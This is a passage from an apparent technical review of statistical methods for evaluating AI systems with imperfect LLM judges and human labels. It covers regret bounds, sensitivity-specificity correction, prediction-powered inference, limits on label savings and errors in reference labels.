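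The best model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of pairs, 17 points below the researchers' 77 percent. Because the labels are imperfect, the difference in accuracy may be larger. If the researchers are equally accurate and all errors are independent, these agreement rates imply that each researcher is right about 87 percent of the time and the model about 64 percent. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so their general ability did not give them better judgment of this kind.

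With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can show that models do worse than the researchers but can't reliably rank the models. The test also favors the researchers because it includes only pairs about which people felt sure, and it doesn't measure how well either group would do on the closer choices that were filtered out. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The labels record which proposals experts prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

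The DeepMind fact-checking study is a clearer case of a model being the better evaluator, because its reference labels were carefully checked and the AI was right more often than the majority vote of about five non-experts.

In Hardy's study of classroom ratings, encoder models could reduce human costs by 80 percent on some tasks and also reduce bias, but GPT models would add so much variance that using them alongside people would make the ratings worse. Hardy could reach these conclusions only after estimating the errors of both the people and the models.

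### What an agreement figure guarantees

Developers use evaluators to make choices, such as which AI system to use, so how much they lose by choosing wrongly matters more than how often an evaluator agrees with human labels. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) measures this loss as regret, the success rate lost by not choosing the best option. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6 percent correct, when always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2 percent correct.

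Researchers often validate an evaluator by running several AI systems on several tasks and reporting the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the real outcomes. Viola calculated the largest regret possible for a given correlation. If a developer uses the evaluator to choose among fifteen or more systems for each task, a correlation of 0.9 does not rule out the worst case, in which the evaluator picks a system that always fails when another would always have succeeded.

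A small example comes very close to that limit. Suppose fifteen systems attempt two tasks. Fourteen succeed on the easy task and one fails, while only one succeeds on the hard task. An evaluator gives these scores, where 1 is the true value of a success and 0 of a failure:

| Task | Real outcomes | Evaluator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 successes, 1 failure | 1 for every system, with the failing one a tiny fraction higher |
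| Hard | 1 success, 14 failures | 0.5 for the successful system, a tiny fraction more for one that fails, 0 for the other 13 |

The correlation between these scores and the real outcomes is 0.90, yet the evaluator picks a failing system on both tasks. Nearly all the correlation comes from knowing which task is easy. With more systems, the few errors that determine the choice have less effect on the correlation, so the correlation needed for any guarantee rises. For K systems, a correlation r can guarantee something only if

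1 − r² < 2.92/K

For r = 0.9, the left side is 0.19, and the right side falls to about 0.19 when there are 15 systems. With 100 systems, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.985.

Published validations rarely meet this standard. AlpacaEval later reported a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's human votes over 38 models. Viola shows that this correlation guarantees nothing about regret. Viola also collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on evaluating robots. None guaranteed that the choice for each task would be within five percentage points of the best, and even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

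Actual losses can be much smaller than Viola's worst-case bounds, which cover every set of scores with the reported correlation, including contrived ones that no real evaluator would produce. In one validation of an LLM judge for web agents, the correlation was 0.965 and the bound allowed a loss of 14.6 points per task, but the judge's choices lost nothing. In a simulated environment for testing robots, the correlation was 0.785 and the bound allowed a loss of 44.7 points, but the actual loss was 1.2. If errors are random, small ones rarely change which system ranks first, so expected regret shrinks faster than the bound as the evaluator improves. In Viola's simulations, the bound was 31 times the actual regret when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.08, and 180 times when the standard deviation was 0.01.

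Real losses can still be large. Another robot simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.834 with real trials, but choosing systems by those scores lost 19.7 points per task. Using the one system with the best average for every task would have lost only 9.7 points. A developer can't tell from the correlation alone which of these situations applies.

Other statistics are more informative for particular decisions. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures an evaluator's ranking errors by the real differences in success rate between the systems it misorders. For each system on each task, it takes the largest difference between that system and any other that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these values. If the evaluator has a single top choice on every task, the regret can't exceed K/2 times the MMRV, where K is the number of systems. In an example with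 three systems, two evaluators both had a correlation of 0.954, but one had a regret of 6.7 points per task and the other 20. Their MMRVs were 0.044 and 0.133, so the bound equals the regret in both cases.

Even a perfect MMRV does not guarantee a good choice when the developer needs one system for all tasks. An evaluator can rank the systems correctly on every task but exaggerate the differences on one of them, so that a specialist at that task gets the highest average. For that decision, the developer also needs each system's real average and its average score from the evaluator. A few trusted labels can help correct those averages, but they don't by themselves bound the loss from choosing by the evaluator's scores. Viola recommends publishing the full tables of scores and outcomes so that readers can calculate the bound for their own decision.

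These bounds all treat the reference outcomes as the standard of success. In robotics, that standard is whether the robot completed the task, although the measured rates can be imprecise when there are few trials. For chatbots, it is often a set of human votes. If voters prefer longer answers even when they are worse, an evaluator with the same preference can have zero regret by this measure and still choose the worse system.

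## Correcting algorithmic judgments with a small number of human labels

Many developers can't afford to have people check every output but don't want to rely entirely on an LLM judge. A common compromise is to have the judge score every output while people label a small random sample, called the calibration set. The developer compares the judge's scores with the human labels on that sample to estimate how often the judge errs, then uses those error rates to correct the overall pass rate. This can give an accurate pass rate even with a mediocre judge, but it saves fewer human labels than one might expect, and it assumes those labels are correct.

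### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Suppose a share θ of a system's outputs are good. The judge accepts good outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity and bad ones at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60 percent of outputs, the true share of good outputs is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent. Out of 100 outputs, the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones.

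The same judge's pass rate overstates the quality of weak systems and understates the quality of strong ones. It passes 42 percent of a system's outputs when 20 percent are good, and 84 percent when 90 percent are good.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, used it to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied the model to 65,704 pairs. If it had marked 5 percent of these as similar, the corrected rate would be only about 2 percent. If it had also made five mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three,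 the corrected rate would be below zero.

### How precise the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Let p be the judge's pass rate on n outputs, s₁ its sensitivity and s₀ its specificity. If the calibration set contains m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

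[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. Reducing the other two requires people to label more outputs. The table applies the formula to the 60 percent example, with 100 good and 100 bad outputs in the calibration set. The table omits minor adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
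|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate on 1,000 outputs | 60% | 57–63% |
| Corrected rate, 1,000 judged outputs | 50% | 40–60% |
| Corrected rate, unlimited judged outputs | 50% | 41–59% |
| 200 human labels, no judge | 50% | 43–57% |

The raw pass rate has a narrow interval that excludes the true value. The corrected interval includes the true value but is wider than the interval from human labels alone, so here the developer would do better without the judge.

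Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge has the lower variance. With unlimited judged outputs and a large calibration set, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) > [(1 − θ)s₀(1 − s₀) + θs₁(1 − s₁)] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.42. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than 85 percent of the time if half the outputs are good, and about 93 percent of the time if 90 percent are good.

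None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges. The correction removed most of the bias. When the researchers used a tenth of the human votes on six older chatbots to correct GPT-4.1-mini's judgments, the 95 percent intervals contained the human win rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

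### Prediction-powered inference

The sensitivity and specificity correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, which wastes information because labels on a random sample also estimate the pass rate directly. Prediction-powered inference uses this information too, by taking the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and adding the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the sample. A later version gives the judge more weight the more closely its verdicts track the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the basic version has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples.

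In the example, the weighted version with 200 labels and unlimited judged outputs gives an interval of about 44 to 56 percent, as narrow as 320 human labels alone would give. With few labels, however, the weight is uncertain. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method can then do worse than using the human labels alone, unless the judge's verdicts correlate strongly enough with the human labels.

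The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, has an advantage when the labelled outputs come from a different source than the new ones. Suppose a developer reuses a calibration set in which 80 percent of outputs are good. Our judge passes 78 percent of that set, so prediction-powered inference adds 2 points to the judge's pass rate on the new outputs. It estimates that 62 percent of them are good, when the true share is 50 percent. The older correction still gives 50 percent, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of good outputs.

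Reusing a judge's measured error rates on a new system is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates there. Suppose 60 percent of system A's outputs are good and 55 percent of system B's are, but B's mistakes are more persuasive. The judge passes 90 percent of good outputs from either system, but it rejects 70 percent of A's bad outputs and only 50 percent of B's. It therefore passes 66 percent of all A's outputs and 72 percent of B's. A developer who corrects both figures with A's error rates estimates that 60 percent of A's outputs and 70 percent of B's are good, and so ranks the worse system 10 points ahead.

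Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. Mistral Large was the judge. On the biology questions, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, but 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into an 11-point error. Sharing one calibration set between the models there produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before sharing them, which requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

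### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

A judge that is no more accurate than the system it evaluates can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this limit holds however many outputs the judge scores and however its scores are combined with the trusted labels.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 percent of the time. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, along with 10 right ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right, so people learn nothing by checking them, but half of the 20 it rejects are wrong. Knowing the verdict reduces the average variance of an answer's correctness from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the developer needs 44 percent fewer labels. If the judge instead misses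 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, the developer needs only 20 percent fewer. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

In general, the largest share of human labels that can be saved is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb for planning studies. Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's accuracy is at least 50 percent but no higher than that of the system it evaluates. The highest achievable ρ² approaches one half as the system's error rate approaches zero.

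The theorem covers pass-or-fail scores, trusted labels on a random sample and unbiased estimates. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge reports probabilities. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. Larger reductions are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. The limit also applies to crowdworkers whose labels stand in for those of experts.

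Dorner and colleagues used models from 2024 to calculate the most that model judgments could reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the reduction could exceed half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to half in some cases.

More recent models have not removed the problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers, giving 56 judge-system pairs. They applied the sensitivity and specificity correction and ignored the cost of running the judge. Only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels than direct checking on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, saved about 31 percent of the labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's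 answers correctly 84 percent of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate. Prediction-powered inference would probably have done better in many of these cases.

Choi and colleagues also tested a simpler way to reduce the number of labels needed. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then checked a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. This works even if the model is overconfident, as long as its accuracy differs between groups.

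### Certifying a system with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes that the system fails too often until the evidence shows otherwise, and it is designed to limit the risk of wrongly certifying a bad system to a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

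Suppose the limit on bad outputs is 25 percent, and the judge rejects 90 percent of bad outputs and 10 percent of good ones. The judge would then reject 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 percent, of the outputs from a system exactly at the limit. To pass, a system needs a rejection rate far enough below 30 percent that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. That margin must also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

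| Evidence | Failure rate at which the system passes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 verdicts, judge's error rates known exactly | about 24% |
| 10,000 verdicts, error rates estimated from 100 human labels | about 19% |
| 100 human labels, no judge | about 18% |

The table assumes that 80 of the 100 labelled outputs are good. Most of the benefit of the 10,000 verdicts disappears because the developer has to estimate how reliable they are. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap.

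In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, the test kept the rate of wrongful certification close to 5 percent. When the judge was accurate, it certified good systems more often than a test based on human labels alone. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but no practical method matched a test given the judge's true error rates. The guarantee relies on approximations that can be inaccurate when failures are rare. If 1 percent of outputs are dangerous, a sample of 100 labeled outputs will include one dangerous output on average, too few to estimate what share of them the judge catches.

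### Judges that are reliably wrong

A judge that picks the better of two answers only 30 percent of the time can still be useful, because reversing its choices makes it right 70 percent of the time. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proved a version of this for panels. If the judges' errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely to be better, the best rule gives a judge with accuracy a the weight

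ln(a / (1 − a))

The natural log of the odds that a judge is correct is 0.85 for a judge with 70 percent accuracy, −0.85 for one with 30 percent and zero for one that guesses. Suppose two judges with 70 percent accuracy choose answer A and one with 30 percent accuracy chooses B. The first two votes put the odds on A at (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Because the third judge is usually wrong, its vote for B raises the odds on A to 12.7 to 1, and the probability of A from 84 to 93 percent.

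Li compared full panels with panels of the most accurate judges on four sets of paired answers with known labels. Without further calibration, dropping weak judges could improve the results. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five judges on all four sets, but it did not beat the top ten on one set. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's average penalty for misplaced confidence was about half that of the top five. The calibration used half of each dataset, which was more than 900 labels for RewardBench 2, so the result is weaker evidence of what a small sample can do.

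Calibration measures a judge's accuracy against human labels, even when those labels are wrong. On questions where people consistently choose the worse answer, a judge that is right 70 percent of the time appears to be right 30 percent of the time, and calibration would reverse its correct verdicts.

### When the human sample is wrong

The methods described so far treat the calibration labels as true. In the earlier example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 50 percent of the system's outputs are good. Suppose people accept 90 percent of the good outputs and 20 percent of the bad ones, and that their errors are independent of the judge's for outputs of the same true quality. The table shows what a developer would find with unlimited human labels.

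| | True value | Value measured against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 79.1% |
| Judge's specificity | 70% | 63.3% |
| Corrected pass rate | 50% | 55% |

The measured sensitivity is lower because some of the outputs that people accepted were bad, and the judge rightly rejected many of them. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.633 − 1)/(0.791 + 0.633 − 1), or 55 percent, which is the share of outputs that people would have accepted if they had labelled everything. When the calibration set is a random sample of the same outputs, both this correction and prediction-powered inference converge on that share.

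Randomly flipped labels also bias a pass rate towards one half. If people reverse 15 percent of their labels at random, a system with 90 percent good outputs appears to have 78 percent.

Reusing an old calibration set can make the error much larger. Suppose the same people label an old set in which 80 percent of the outputs are good. A third of the outputs they reject are then good, and the judge accepts most of these, so its measured specificity falls to 50 percent and its measured sensitivity rises to 87 percent. Using these figures to correct the new system's pass rate gives 27 percent. With correct labels, either set would have given 50 percent.

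If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as people, it appears to have perfect sensitivity and specificity, and the correction changes nothing. For example, suppose 50 percent of a system's outputs are good, and the judge and people both wrongly accept the same 20 percent of all outputs but make no other mistakes. The pass rate is 70 percent both before and after the correction.

### Allowing for errors in the human labels

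Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls the resulting distortion gold standard bias.

Choi and colleagues extend the correction to human errors. If the developer knows people's sensitivity and specificity, it can put them into the same formula. In the example, people accept 55 percent of outputs, so the true rate is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 50 percent. If human and judge errors are independent given an output's true quality, the developer can also recover the judge's real error rates.

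This correction roughly doubles the number of ordinary labels needed for the same precision, even if the human error rates are known exactly. The developer usually has to estimate those rates from a smaller set of outputs that experts have checked carefully. If that set contains 50 good and 50 bad outputs, the final estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many ordinary labels people supply. Expert labels on a random sample of 100 outputs would give the same margin without any ordinary labels, so the extra correction is worthwhile only if the ordinary evaluators are more accurate than in this example. Choi and colleagues derived the method but did not test it with real human errors.

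If nobody knows how accurate the evaluators are, a single label per output can't determine the true pass rate, but a developer may still be able to give a range. The 2022 study of diagnostic tests calculates which values of a new test's sensitivity and specificity are compatible with the data, instead of giving a single estimate. The same idea applies to pass rates. If people accept 55 percent of outputs, and their sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and their specificity between 0.75 and 0.85, the true rate is between 43 and 57 percent, and collecting more labels would not narrow that range.

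Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use labels from at least three imperfect sources, such as people and different language models, instead of trusted labels. Like Dawid and Skene, they estimate each source's error rates from patterns of agreement. But they allow the rates to vary with observed features of the text, so a long or difficult text can mislead several sources without invalidating the method. The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent given those features and the true label. With more than three sources, a developer can partly test this assumption, but the method can still treat a mistake as correct if every source shares it for reasons the features don't capture.

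For some decisions, the developer needs only a ranking of systems. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved that one judge can rank systems correctly without any trusted labels if it gives pass-or-fail scores, makes errors at the same rates for every system and passes good outputs more often than bad ones. A system's pass rate then rises with the true share of its outputs that are good, though it isn't enough to calculate that share. With three or more grades, even unlimited data may not determine the ranking. A judge's middle grade could include good answers that it underrates or bad ones that it overrates, and which of two systems ranks higher may depend on which kind of error is more common.
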